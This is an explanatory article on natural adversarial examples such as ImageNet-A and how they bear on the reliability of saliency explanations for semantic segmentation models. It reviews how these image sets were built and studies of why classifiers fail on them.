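# Natural adversarial examples and the reliability of saliency explanations in image segmentation

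## Background: segmentation models, adversarial examples and saliency maps

Semantic segmentation is a computer vision task in which a model assigns a class, such as road, person or tumour, to every pixel of an image. Developers use it in automated driving, medical imaging and satellite image analysis. The models are neural networks with millions of parameters, and nobody can tell from reading those parameters why a model labelled a particular patch of pixels as road. A common remedy is a saliency map, a picture that scores each input pixel or region by its influence on a chosen model output, so that a person can check what the model responded to.

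Natural adversarial examples, which are unmodified real images that people label correctly but a given model gets badly wrong, are a hard case for saliency maps. The Vilnius University doctoral dissertation *Post-Hoc Explainable Semantic Image Segmentation* (Gipiškis, 2025) lists their effect on explanations of segmentation models among the field's open issues.

### Logits, probabilities and masks

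An image classifier takes in a whole photograph and returns one class. The photograph enters as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. The layers of the network transform this grid until the last layer produces one raw score, or logit, for each class the model knows. For an image x and C classes, Gipiškis writes these scores as g(x) = (g_1(x), …, g_C(x)). The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

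p_c = exp(g_c) / (exp(g_1) + … + exp(g_C))

Suppose a classifier has three classes and gives a photograph the logits 2.0 for dog, 1.0 for sheep and 0.1 for boat. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which sum to about 11.21. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, so the classifier predicts dog. The 0.66 is computed from the logits alone, so it does not mean that the model is right about such photographs two times in three. A model can give a wrong class a probability close to 1.

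A segmentation model does the same for each pixel. With 21 classes and an image of 192 by 192 pixels, it computes 21 logits at each of 36,864 positions, or 774,144 in all. It then assigns each pixel the class with the highest logit. The pixels labeled dog form the predicted dog mask. An annotator creates the true mask by outlining the dog by hand.

A segmentation model gives each pixel its own label, but the logits for that pixel depend on a wide area around it. This context helps the model distinguish a grey patch of road from a grey patch of wall, though the model can also rely on it too heavily. Gipiškis cites a case in which a U-Net, a widely used segmentation network, detected the sky mainly because of the trees next to it.

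Two standard scores compare a predicted mask A with a true mask B. The Dice coefficient divides twice the number of shared pixels by the combined size of the two masks, and intersection over union (IoU) divides the shared pixels by all the pixels that belong to at least one of them:

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If the model marks 100 pixels as dog, the annotator marks 80, and 60 pixels are in both masks, then Dice is 2 × 60 / (100 + 80), or 0.67. The union holds 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 pixels, so IoU is 60/120, or 0.50. Both scores run from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match, and Dice is higher than IoU for any partial overlap. The U-Nets that Gipiškis trained reached a mean Dice of 0.778 on photographs of peaches, where they had to find the line along which a machine cuts the fruit, and 0.693 on drone photographs with 20 classes.

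Neither score shows what kind of mistake the model made. A mask that misses the dog's head can score the same as one that includes a strip of grass. As Gipiškis notes, splitting a bus into three separate fragments may lower the score very little if the fragments cover most of it. If the model outlines the dog perfectly but labels it sheep, Dice and IoU for the dog class are both 0, the same as if it had missed the dog.

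### Perturbation adversarial examples

A perturbation adversarial example is an image with a small change computed to make a model err. The change is often too faint for a person to see, as in the best-known case, where a classifier labels a panda as a gibbon. Segmentation models are vulnerable too. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation* (2017) showed on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, that an attacker can make a network replace the correct labels across entire regions of an image with plausible wrong ones.

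A natural adversarial example has no attacker behind it and no hidden change. The best-known collection, ImageNet-A, consists of ordinary photographs.

### Gradient, occlusion and Grad-CAM maps

The simplest saliency map for a classifier shows how strongly the logit of one class would respond to a slight change in each pixel. In mathematical terms it is the gradient of that logit with respect to the image:

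G(x, c) = ∂g_c(x)/∂x

The gradient has one number for every colour value in the image. If raising a pixel's red value by 0.01 would raise the dog logit by 0.03, the number for that red value is about 3. If the logit would not change, the number is 0. One backward pass through the network computes all of these numbers. People who want to see only the size of a pixel's effect, not its direction, plot the absolute values.

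The choice of class c matters most when the model is wrong. If a classifier labels a dog as a sheep, the map for sheep shows which pixels the sheep score is sensitive to, and the map for dog shows the same for the dog score, which should have been higher. The two maps can look quite different even though the photograph and the model are the same.

An occlusion map shows how far the chosen score falls when a small patch covers each part of the image in turn. Grad-CAM follows the gradient back only to a late layer of the network, uses it to weight that layer's coarse internal maps, adds them together, and enlarges the result to the size of the image.

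These methods measure slightly different things, and each has drawbacks. A gradient measures the effect of tiny changes, so it gives little indication of what would happen if the object vanished, and gradient maps tend to be noisy. Occlusion removes parts of the image, but the result may be unlike anything in the training data. It is also slow, because each patch needs its own pass through the network, and Gipiškis used 2,752 patches of 10 by 10 pixels to explain the segmentation of one photograph of an aeroplane. Grad-CAM takes little compute, but enlarging its map can harm the fine detail that segmentation depends on.

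A saliency map for a segmentation model also requires a target region, the set of output pixels whose scores the map explains. A map for a single pixel is easy to compute but nearly useless, since a viewer would need thousands of them to understand one mask. Gipiškis therefore adds up the logits of the chosen class over the region and computes the map for the total.

None of these maps can be checked against a ground truth, because annotators can outline a dog but cannot mark the pixels that a network used. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests of faithfulness, the degree to which a map marks what the model used and nothing else. For example, they might cover the pixels that the map ranks highest and see whether the score drops. A map can fail such a test even if it looks sensible to a person, or pass even if it looks odd.

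### The open question

Gipiškis mentions natural adversarial examples in a passage on the safety and robustness of explanation methods. He writes that training and test sets usually lack adversarial examples, which can leave deployed models vulnerable. When the most salient regions lie outside the object, he writes, the cause may be a misguided prediction or an adversarial influence. He suggests that natural adversarial examples and their influence on explanations in segmentation "could be investigated as well", but does not say in that passage what would count as such an image for a model that labels pixels, or how to investigate their influence.

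The suggestion is slightly older than the dissertation. *Explainable AI (XAI) in Image Segmentation in Medicine, Industry, and Beyond* (Gipiškis, Tsai and Kurasova, 2024), a survey posted in May 2024, the year before the dissertation, contains almost the same paragraph in its list of open issues.

The dissertation's own experiments used perturbation adversarial examples. In one, Gipiškis altered a drone photograph so that the saliency map for vegetation turned into the map for a person, while the mask changed only a little. This shows that an attacker can change the explanation with little effect on the output, but it is weak evidence about natural images, because the attack adjusted the picture over hundreds of steps specifically to change the saliency map. An ordinary photograph has no such adjustments, so if its map is misleading, the cause is the model, the explanation method or the viewer's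 reading of the map.

Gipiškis argues that explanations of segmentation are most useful when the segmentation is incorrect, and natural adversarial examples are by definition images that the model segments incorrectly. He also observes that researchers had critically tested the failures of explanation methods in classification but not in segmentation.

### Studies since the dissertation

Eight searches of the preprint archive arXiv found no study that measures how natural adversarial examples affect saliency maps for segmentation. The searches did not cover medical databases or the general web, so such a study may exist. A direct test would need a segmentation model, unaltered photographs on which that model fails badly, and some check of the maps against the model's behaviour. Several recent works include some of these elements.

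Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) did the closest related work in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*. They tested the faithfulness of four kinds of map on three pretrained segmentation models. Within the target region, they covered the 20% of pixels ranked highest by a map, then measured how far the model's average probability for the class fell across the region. Maps made by covering parts of the image did best on this test, while a gradient method was faster and steadier under small disturbances such as noise and blur. The work partly fills a gap that Gipiškis had identified, the lack of a benchmark for explanations in segmentation.

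It does not cover the harder images, though. The photographs came from Pascal VOC and SBD, two standard collections, and were not selected for causing models to fail. Sakib and colleagues also took the target region from the annotator's mask and always explained the correct class. If a model labelled a sheep as a dog, their procedure would explain the low score for sheep rather than the predicted dog mask that a puzzled user would ask about.

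Saliency maps can also vary with the explanation method. *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations* (2025) adapted Grad-CAM and six related methods to a network that locates the tips of cracks. The maps differed considerably between methods, whereas earlier work on classification had reported more consistent patterns. Anyone comparing maps on easy and hard photographs would have to use the same method for both, to avoid confusing the effect of the method with the effect of the photographs.

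Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026), in *Right Regions, Wrong Labels*, studied a failure of segmentation rather than its explanation. They trained models on data in which an object's category correlated with the surrounding scene, then tested them on rarer combinations. The stronger the correlation in training, the more often the models gave an object's pixels the wrong foreground class in the rarer combinations, even where the outline was largely correct. This suggests what a natural adversarial example might look like in segmentation, but the images were chosen for their combination of object and scene, not because a model had failed on them.

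Other studies use natural adversarial examples, but with classifiers. *NatADiff* (2025) shows gradient heatmaps for three ImageNet-A photographs that a ResNet-50, a standard classifier, got wrong. Each map explains the wrong class that the network predicted. In one, the gradient is concentrated around a school bus and the snowbanks beside the road, which suggests that the network associates vehicles next to snowbanks with snowploughs. In another, it is concentrated on a snail and its shadow, which the network took for a cockroach. These interpretations are plausible, but three examples cannot show how often such maps are right. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) also used ImageNet-A, to test whether a classifier that masks out parts of its input would be more robust. For those photographs it reports how often the model named the object correctly,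 which does not measure whether a map was faithful.

A few studies examine explanations under distribution shift, when the images a model is used on differ from those it was trained on. *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts* (2025) proposed a method that gives more compact and stable explanations on unfamiliar data. Stability is useful, but it does not guarantee that a saliency map is correct.

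In the largest of these tests, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two classifiers on chest X-rays from one American hospital and examined 303,768 decisions per model there and at sites in California and Vietnam. They measured how strongly each saliency map concentrated on the chest and added this figure to an error detector that already used the model's confidence. The detector's score, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, never rose by more than 0.011. Because the images were unaltered and the errors were real, this result is more relevant than one from an attack would be. But the classifiers gave one answer per finding rather than a segmentation mask, and most of the X-rays were not hard cases in the way ImageNet-A photographs are.

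"Influence on explanations" can mean several things. For example, a model might label a sheep on a beach as a dog, with a saliency map that highlights the sand. If the sand did affect the prediction, the map is faithful, and the explanation is unharmed in that sense. The map may still not help anyone detect the error, because maps for correctly labelled sheep might highlight the ground just as strongly. Even if maps do differ on errors, they don't help a person who accepts the mask anyway. Faithfulness, error detection and usefulness to people therefore need separate evidence, and studying any of them requires first deciding which photographs count as natural adversarial examples.

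## What makes an unaltered image adversarial

A model errs on an unaltered photograph x when the class with the highest logit, written argmax_c g_c(x), differs from y, the class on which people agree:

argmax_c g_c(x) ≠ y

A photograph is a natural adversarial example for a model only if the model makes a serious error on it, not a small one such as mistaking one breed of terrier for another.

*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019), which introduced ImageNet-A, starts from an older definition of an adversarial example as an input that an attacker designs to make a model fail. Nobody designs an ordinary photograph for that purpose, but someone can make a set of photographs adversarial by going through a great many and keeping the ones that the model gets wrong. In *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), Basart, who co-wrote the earlier paper, compares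 the selected photographs to the work of a hypothetical adversarial photographer, who can choose any viewpoint but does not retouch the picture.

Basart also gives a formal definition of a perturbation adversarial example. An attacker adds a small change ε to an image x and succeeds if the model's prediction changes:

argmax_c g_c(x) ≠ argmax_c g_c(x + ε)

The limit on the size of the perturbation ε is a proxy for requiring that a person still see the same thing. This definition compares the model's predictions on two images and does not mention the true class. A natural adversarial example has no paired image, so the model's prediction can only be compared with the label people give. The cause of the error is harder to isolate because there is no correctly classified original to subtract from the photograph.

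Several other kinds of difficult image fall outside the definition. ImageNet-C, a robustness test, consists of photographs with noise, blur and weather effects added by software, so its images are altered, even though nobody tuned the changes against a model. ObjectNet consists of real photographs with controlled backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, but model failure was not a criterion for selecting them. The definition also excludes mislabelled photographs, because a model that answers "fox" for a photograph of a fox tagged "dog" is right. It excludes photographs of things the model has no class for, because none of the model's possible answers is correct.

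Anyone using the term also has to name the exact model. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that two particular ResNet-50 networks misclassified. Hendrycks and colleagues then trained another ResNet-50 from scratch, with the same architecture but different learned parameters, and it classified 2.17% of the photographs correctly, or about 163 out of 7,500. Those photographs are not adversarial for the new network, but their small number suggests that most of the errors do not depend on chance differences between training runs.

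Agreement among people is also a matter of degree. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students classified about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly, so even people who know the classes well misclassify about one photograph in ten.

### How ImageNet-A was built

ImageNet-A uses adversarial filtration, which builds a test set from only the images that a chosen model fails on. Language researchers had already used filtration to remove the easiest test questions. Hendrycks and colleagues also removed images of intermediate difficulty, keeping only the hardest.

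"Natural Adversarial Examples" started with 200 of the 1,000 classes in the standard version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The 200 were different enough that confusing any two would be a glaring mistake. The paper argues that mistaking a Persian cat for a candle reveals far more about a model's faults than mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. It excluded rare classes such as snow leopard, products that had changed since 2012 such as the iPod, vague classes such as spiral, and classes that often serve as a backdrop, such as valley. It also excluded groups that tend to appear together, such as honeycomb, bee and bee house.

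They then downloaded photographs of the 200 classes from iNaturalist, where users upload and label pictures of wildlife, from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and through the search engine DuckDuckGo. ImageNet's own test set was too small, because the first round of filtering would have left some classes with no photographs.

The researchers did that filtering with two ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. They trained one further on the 200 classes alone, and for the other they used only the 200 relevant logits out of 1,000. Each network classified ten crops of every photograph, which in the usual procedure are five patches and their mirror images. The researchers deleted a photograph if the networks got any crop right or if either network gave the true class a probability above 15%. They therefore deleted even a misclassified photograph if a network gave 30% to the right class and 40% to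 a wrong one.

Some confusions, such as Persian cat with lynx, were far too common among the remaining photographs. The researchers wanted a wide variety of errors, so they made a shortlist in which each confusion appeared at most 15 times. Graduate students, who had to memorise the classes, then spent several months selecting photographs from the shortlist by hand. They chose clear pictures that showed a recognisable object from only one of the classes. The finished set has 7,500 photographs.

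The dragonfly class shows how much each step removed. The researchers downloaded 81,413 dragonfly photographs from iNaturalist. Filtering with the two networks left 8,925 of them, or 11%, and the shortlist had 1,452. If a confusion means a pair of true and predicted class, the limit of 15 implies that the networks had mistaken dragonflies for at least 97 different things. The students picked 80 photographs from the shortlist, about one in a thousand of the original download, and could have picked hundreds more with more time. None of these numbers is an error rate for dragonflies, because the 8,925 include unclear pictures and wrong tags, and the filter also removed photographs if just one of ten crops was classified correctly.

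The original filter considers the model's confidence in the true class and sets no minimum for its confidence in the wrong one, so ImageNet-A includes misclassifications made with low confidence as well as high. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) incorrectly states that the filter also deleted photographs that the model had misclassified with low confidence.

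### ImageNet-O and unknown classes

Hendrycks and colleagues also built a companion set, ImageNet-O, of 2,000 photographs of things the model has no class for. They removed the 1,000 standard classes from ImageNet-22K and kept images that a ResNet-50 assigned to one of those classes with high confidence. They then selected clear pictures by hand. One example is a photograph of a tyrannosaur, which looks somewhat like a triceratops, one of the standard classes.

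Accuracy is not a useful measure on these photographs, because a network without a tyrannosaur class cannot give the right answer. It can at best give every class a low probability. The test therefore measures whether the network's highest probability is lower for unknown objects than for familiar ones. A ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, slightly below the score of about 16.7% expected from random guessing. Hendrycks and colleagues call both sets "natural adversarial examples", but only ImageNet-A fits the definition used here, because the model could have classified its photographs correctly.

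### What the errors look like

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the errors they noticed while looking through tens of thousands of candidate photographs. They did not count the errors of each type, so their list shows which types exist but not how common each is.

Some errors come from overgeneralising a visual pattern. Networks confused metal with sundials, thin radiating lines with harvestmen (long-legged relatives of spiders), and digital clocks with keyboards and calculators. Other errors come from relying too heavily on colour and texture. In one demonstration, a network labelled a picture "banana" with high confidence, but labelled it correctly after the researchers changed the colours. This is better evidence than judging the cause by eye, because only the colours differed between the versions.

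Backgrounds cause another group of errors. A classifier learns to attach one label to a whole photograph, so anything that often appears next to an object can become evidence for it. The researchers found networks that associated wood with nails, snow with shovels, dumpsters with garbage trucks, and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. These are spurious cues, features that accompany a class in the training data without being part of it. The researchers' heatmaps for several photographs suggest that the network responded to the background.

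Predictions can also change abruptly when the scene barely changes. In a video of a swimming alligator, the predicted class switched between unrelated things from frame to frame. Networks classified other pictures of alligators as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. A natural adversarial example normally has no nearly identical image to compare it with. Neighbouring video frames come closest to providing one, since they can get different predictions without anyone computing a perturbation.

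### Cluttered scenes and small objects

A network can misclassify a photo of a fox because it does not recognise the fox's odd pose or because it cannot pick the fox out of a busy scene. Li and colleagues suspected that the scene caused much of the difficulty of ImageNet-A. They compared its images of stingrays and red foxes with those in ImageNet and found that the ImageNet-A backgrounds were larger, more cluttered and more unusual. For example, most of ImageNet's stingrays were in water, while some of ImageNet-A's were lying on the shore or hanging in the air.

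To test the idea, they replaced the classifier with an object detector, which draws boxes around objects and classifies the contents of each box. They trained it on ImageNet photographs in which annotators had boxed an object, and used the class of its most confident box as the prediction for the whole photograph. With ResNeXt-101 as the underlying network, accuracy rose from 5.85% to 22.31%. The detector used larger images than the classifier, but this explains little of the gain, since the same classifier reached only 7.43% after further training at the larger size. But the detector also learned from the boxes, which the classifier never saw, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the background.

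Cropping by hand gives a cleaner test. Ten volunteers drew a tight box around the object in each photograph, and Li and colleagues showed the networks only what was inside. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0% to 25.17%. It started at zero because the photographs had been filtered to keep only those it misclassified, so almost any change to the input would have raised its accuracy. But the accuracy of a ResNeXt-50, which was not used in the filtering, rose almost as much, from 4.81% to 29.42%, so the selection probably explains little of the improvement.

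Cropping removes the background, but it also makes the object larger, because the network receives every crop enlarged to its standard input of 224 by 224 pixels. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues sorted the crops by size and fed each group to ResNet-50 at roughly the size the object had occupied in the full picture. Accuracy was 16.94%. On this reckoning, about two thirds of the gain came from removing the background and one third from enlarging the object. The split is rough, because a network trained on large inputs is at a disadvantage with very small ones whatever they show. The researchers then doubled the size of every input:

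| Object's larger dimension as a share of the image | Photographs | Correct after cropping, object at original size | Correct after cropping, size doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1/2 | 2,140 | 11.92% | 13.83% |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 2,213 | 23.77% | 30.95% |
| 1/8 to 1/4 | 2,034 | 19.71% | 37.61% |
| 1/16 to 1/8 | 868 | 7.60% | 27.53% |
| 1/32 to 1/16 | 118 | 0.85% | 6.78% |
| All | 7,373 | 16.94% | 27.03% |

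Size matters for smaller objects. When the object spanned between a sixteenth and an eighth of the image, doubling its size raised accuracy from 7.60% to 27.53%. But in 29% of the photographs the object spanned more than half of the image, and ResNet-50 still failed on 86% of these after cropping and doubling. Neither clutter nor small size can explain those errors. Over the whole set, the network remained wrong on 73% of the photographs, so clutter and small size account for a minor share of its failures.

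Li and colleagues then built a smaller set, ImageNet-A-Plus, to minimise the effect of the background. They dropped photographs with very small objects and those that ResNet-50 could recognise once cropped. They cropped the other 3,286 until the object filled about as much of the picture as it usually does in ImageNet. A version of EfficientNet-B7, one of the best networks of the time, classified 49.57% of these photographs correctly, compared with 35.48% before cropping. Apart from those due to background, the remaining errors looked familiar. ResNet-50 mistook a chameleon for a lynx and a red fox for a flamingo, perhaps because of their unusual shapes.

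People did better on these photographs, though far from perfectly. Of four volunteers, two failed a qualifying test on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the other two got 79.5% and 76.7% right on a sample of 600. Both were right on 384, only one was right on 169, and neither was right on 47. If the definition required every person tested to name the class, more than a third of the sample would be excluded. However, the volunteers had to choose among 200 classes they had just learned, so some of their mistakes may have come from confusing the names rather than from failing to see what was in the photograph.

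Li and colleagues conclude that a classifier need not cope with clutter or small objects on its own, because many vision systems use it only as a component and locate objects by other means. This is reasonable for systems that propose boxes before they classify, but it does not apply to a semantic segmentation network such as a U-Net, which proposes no boxes.

### Zooming in without knowing where the object is

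The volunteers who cropped the photographs knew what they were looking for, but in *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) simply enlarged each ImageNet-A photograph and kept only the middle. This raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. It works because ImageNet-A has a strong centre bias. Crops taken around the centre gave results up to 25 percentage points better than crops taken elsewhere, compared with a gap of 1 to 5 points in most of the other test sets they examined. A network could therefore improve on ImageNet-A by learning to concentrate on the middle of the picture, without recognising unusual objects any better.

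In the same study, Taesiri and colleagues report a much higher figure, 66.68% for ResNet-50, but it is not an accuracy. They gave each network 324 versions of every photograph, at 36 scales and nine positions, and counted a success if it got any version right. Someone who knows the answer therefore has to pick out the successful version. With 200 classes, 324 independent random guesses would include the right one about 80% of the time, and the researchers put the chance level at 100%.

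A fairer test uses the network's most confident answer across a set of zoomed-in crops, which requires no knowledge of where the object is. Taesiri and colleagues found that ResNet-50 got 16.11% right this way, compared with 25.17% on hand-drawn crops.

Better framing does not help every model. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on vast numbers of images and text from the internet, performed worse when the researchers zoomed in on the centre. They suggest that CLIP needs some background to recognise an object. So whether clutter makes a photograph difficult also depends on the model.

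### Wrong labels

Adversarial filtration collects label errors along with model errors. If a photograph is mislabeled, a good model's prediction will differ from the label, and the filter will keep the photograph. As models improve, they make fewer real errors, so mislabeled photographs can make up a growing share of what the filter keeps unless somebody checks the labels by hand.

Careful manual selection left few ambiguous or mislabelled photographs in ImageNet-A. Li and colleagues removed 127 of the 7,500 photographs (1.7%) because they showed objects from several classes or volunteers could not recognise the object even when they knew the label. One photograph labelled "ambulance" contained no ambulance, and the supposed cucumber slices in another were eyeshades.

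Taesiri and colleagues found far more label errors when they filtered with a stronger model. They collected 13,925 images that CLIP got wrong in all 324 versions, drawing on ImageNet-A and several other test sets, some made up of sketches or artificially corrupted pictures. They removed 295 that were plainly unusable, such as an all-black picture labelled "great white shark". They removed another 2,280 after annotators checked the doubtful labels, and 370 more from overlapping classes, such as tub and bathtub. In all they discarded 21% of the images, but they still list label noise, estimated at 14.7%, as a limitation of the resulting set, ImageNet-Hard.

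*When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), an analysis of the remaining errors on ImageNet, includes four images that every person tested got wrong and the model got right. It also includes images that everyone got right and the model got wrong, and only these fit the definition of a natural adversarial example.

### Borderline cases

The definition is harder to apply when the object is tiny. In the bottom group of the table above, the object spans 7 to 14 pixels of a 224-pixel input. A person may easily recognise it in the original photograph, but the network receives only a reduced copy. Li and colleagues remark that people cannot recognise many tiny objects either. A fair comparison would show people the same reduced copy. If they can still name the object, the photograph is adversarial for the network. Otherwise, the resizing has destroyed the information, and the photograph is adversarial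 only for the whole system, which includes the resizing.

A photograph with two valid labels does not qualify as adversarial. Li and colleagues found one that showed a pug with a basketball, and a model that answered "basketball" would not be badly wrong, even if the official label were "pug". The problem grows when a model can choose among all 1,000 classes, because the makers of ImageNet-A checked for overlap only among their 200. For example, a ResNeXt-50 labelled a garter snake on stony ground "stone wall", which at least partly describes the scene. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) first sets aside errors that arise from overlapping classes or missing extra labels, treating them as faults in the labelling. It then sorts the remaining errors into types such as confusions between closely related classes and errors due to spurious correlations. Likewise, before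 calling a photograph adversarial, a researcher should check the model's answer against every label that people would accept.

A photograph that newer models classify correctly can still be a natural adversarial example for older ones. In tests by Taesiri and colleagues, CLIP correctly classified 71.28% of ImageNet-A, but those photographs are still adversarial for the ResNet-50 networks used to select them. Models also do not fall into a single order of strength. CLIP scored 1.86% on ImageNet-Hard, whose images the researchers had chosen because CLIP failed on them, while EfficientNet-L2, a classifier that works at a higher resolution, scored 39.00%. A researcher who wants natural adversarial examples for a segmentation model therefore has to find images on which that particular model fails, rather than reuse ImageNet-A.

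## Why standard training and test sets miss these images

According to the Vilnius dissertation, a lack of adversarial examples in standard image sets can leave deployed models vulnerable. The argument for unaltered photographs is that hard ones turn up when people use a model, but standard training and test sets contain few of them, so a good test score overstates how reliable the model is. Replacing the model does not remove the problem, because different models fail on the same images.

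Suppose that 5% of the images a model meets in use are hard, and that it gets 2% of those right and 90% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is

0.05 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.856

or 85.6%. A test set with no hard images would give 90%, which is only 4.4 points too high. For the hard images themselves, however, 90% is too high by 88 points, and they account for a third of all the model's errors (4.9 of every 14.4). Adding the missing 5% to the test set would correct the average without exposing the failure, since a model that is right 85.6% of the time on every kind of image gets the same score.

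More generally, if a share h of images is hard, and the model's accuracy is a_h on those and a_e on the others, a test without hard images overstates overall accuracy by

h × (a_e − a_h)

With the accuracies above, the overstatement is 0.09 points if one image in a thousand is hard and 17.6 points if one in five is. ImageNet-A gives an idea of a_h but very little information about h.

### How often hard images turn up

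People took all the photographs in ImageNet-A and posted them online, so such images do exist outside the laboratory, but how often they occur is much less certain. Hendrycks and colleagues mention bad weather and obscured objects as conditions that may occur when a model is in use, and Basart points to self-driving vehicles and medical diagnosis as areas where reliability matters, but neither source measures how common hard images are. *Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021), a large comparison of classifiers, rates the frequency of "natural noise" as high, but it gives no figure to support the rating, and the category combines ImageNet-A with blur and noise added by software.

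*Xray-Visual Models* (Mishra, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that benchmark results can fail to carry over to other images. It compares Meta's X-Ray models with Perception Encoder, another Meta model that does very well on public benchmarks. One task was to judge whether two items had similar content, scored on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The large version of Perception Encoder scored 88.5 when both items were advertisements but 56.1 when one was an Instagram video. An X-Ray model of similar size scored 90.2 and 67.0. X-Ray had the advantage of being trained on Facebook and Instagram posts, and matching videos to advertisements is a different task from naming an object. The result supports the general worry about benchmarks, but it doesn't show how often a classifier is given photographs like those in ImageNet-A.

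*Lost in Translation* (2024) reports that modern networks still change their predictions when an image changes in small, realistic ways, such as the one-pixel shifts that happen whenever a camera moves. It also reports that DINO, a network that learns from unlabelled images, is even less robust to these changes on ImageNet-A.

A developer can estimate the share of hard images by having people label a random sample of the images the model receives and counting the model's serious errors. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 50 hard images if the share were 5%, but only about one if it were 0.1%, so estimating a small share takes a very large sample.

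### What ImageNet's own images leave out

ImageNet's test images tend to be simple, clear close-ups. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an earlier attempt to replicate the test set as closely as possible. Matching the original's difficulty apparently required choosing the photographs that crowd workers found easiest and most obvious. They also cite classifiers that ignore how the regions of an image are arranged and still perform competitively on ImageNet, perhaps because the test is too easy.

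The set is also small. The version Tang and colleagues use has 50 test images for each of 1,000 classes. If ImageNet photographs passed the ResNet-50 filter at the 11% rate of the iNaturalist dragonflies, a typical class would keep five or six. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues say some classes would have had none left after the first round. This suggests that ImageNet has a smaller proportion of hard photographs than iNaturalist, although dragonflies may be harder than most classes, and wrong tags inflate the 11%.

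Hendrycks and colleagues also measured how far ImageNet-A is from ImageNet with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A standard network called Inception computes a list of features for each image, and the FID compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of those features in two collections:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and two collections with the same mean and covariance have a distance of 0. The distance between ImageNet's validation and test sets is about 0.99. ImageNet-A is 50.40 from the validation set and about 50.25 from the test set. A developer who tunes a model on the validation set and checks it on the test set is therefore using almost the same kind of image both times.

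The FID shows that the collections differ, but not that one is harder. Photographs of unfamiliar but easy subjects could produce an equally high FID. Some of the distance may also come from the mix of classes, because ImageNet-A covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000.

### Failures that different models share

If a photograph fooled only the network used to select it, a developer could switch to another model or compare the outputs of two. Two models that each err on 10% of images would both be wrong on only 1% if their errors were independent, but on the full 10% if they erred on the same images.

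ImageNet-A can be used to test whether classifiers' errors are independent. Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% of standard ImageNet photographs right on the same 200 classes. If DenseNet-121's errors were independent of ResNet-50's, it should do about as well on photographs that ResNet-50 gets wrong as on any others. Hendrycks and colleagues found that it got 2.16% right, almost the same as the 2.17% of a newly trained ResNet-50. Photographs from Flickr and iNaturalist may be harder in general, which makes 90% a somewhat generous expectation, but that could hardly explain a fall to 2%. The students' estimated accuracy of about 90% also shows that most of the photographs can be recognised.

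Weaker and stronger networks also failed on most of the photographs. AlexNet, a much older design, classified 1.77% correctly, compared with 0.5% for random guessing among 200 classes. ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, got 6.05%, and Res2Net-152, which has redesigned internal blocks, got 22.4%. DeiT-base is a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates them to each other instead of sliding small filters over it as a convolutional network does. Even with this very different structure, it got only 28.2%.

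This was not guaranteed. Hendrycks and colleagues note that in language research, questions that caused the model BERT to fail did not reliably cause the weaker GPT-1 to fail. They also cite a study in which most adversarial images made by perturbation transferred only within a family of related networks.

Two networks that each have an accuracy of 2% may still give different wrong answers. One may call a fox a flamingo and the other a lynx. A system that compares them could use the disagreement as a warning, though the disagreement would not show which answer is right, if either is.

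### What more data did for a ResNet-50

If the trouble is that training sets lack hard images, adding images ought to help. Hendrycks and colleagues tried several kinds of extra data, along with ways of varying the existing data, on the same architecture:

| Change to a ResNet-50 | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| None | 2.17% |
| Pretraining on Places365, a collection of scenes | 1.56% |
| Adversarial training, which reduces sensitivity to perturbations | 1.68% |
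| Transferring textures from artworks onto training images | 2.30% |
| AugMix, which blends several distortions of an image | 3.8% |
| Cutout, which blanks out random regions | 4.4% |
| Moment Exchange, which swaps feature statistics between images | 5.5% |
| Mixup, which blends two images and their labels | 6.6% |
| CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another | 7.3% |
| Pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 11.41% |

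ImageNet-21K has about 14 million images, roughly ten times as many as the standard training set, but training on it raised accuracy by only 9.24 points. Adversarial training slightly lowered accuracy, so making models resistant to computed perturbations did not make them more accurate on hard natural photographs.

The researchers also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A. Its accuracy on the remaining 20% stayed below 2%, and the true class was among its five best guesses less than 5% of the time. The fine-tuning set had only about 30 photographs per class. Because ImageNet-A limits how often the same confusion appears, the held-out photographs would often involve different mistakes from those in the fine-tuning set. The experiment shows that a few thousand varied examples were not enough to correct this network's errors, though a larger number of hard training images might still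 help.

Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that better architectures were more promising than more data. Res2Net-50 reached 14.59% accuracy without the larger dataset, and DeiT-small, a transformer with a similar number of parameters, reached about 19%. But DeiT's training includes Mixup, which had raised a ResNet-50's accuracy by more than four points, so DeiT-small's lead was not due to architecture alone.

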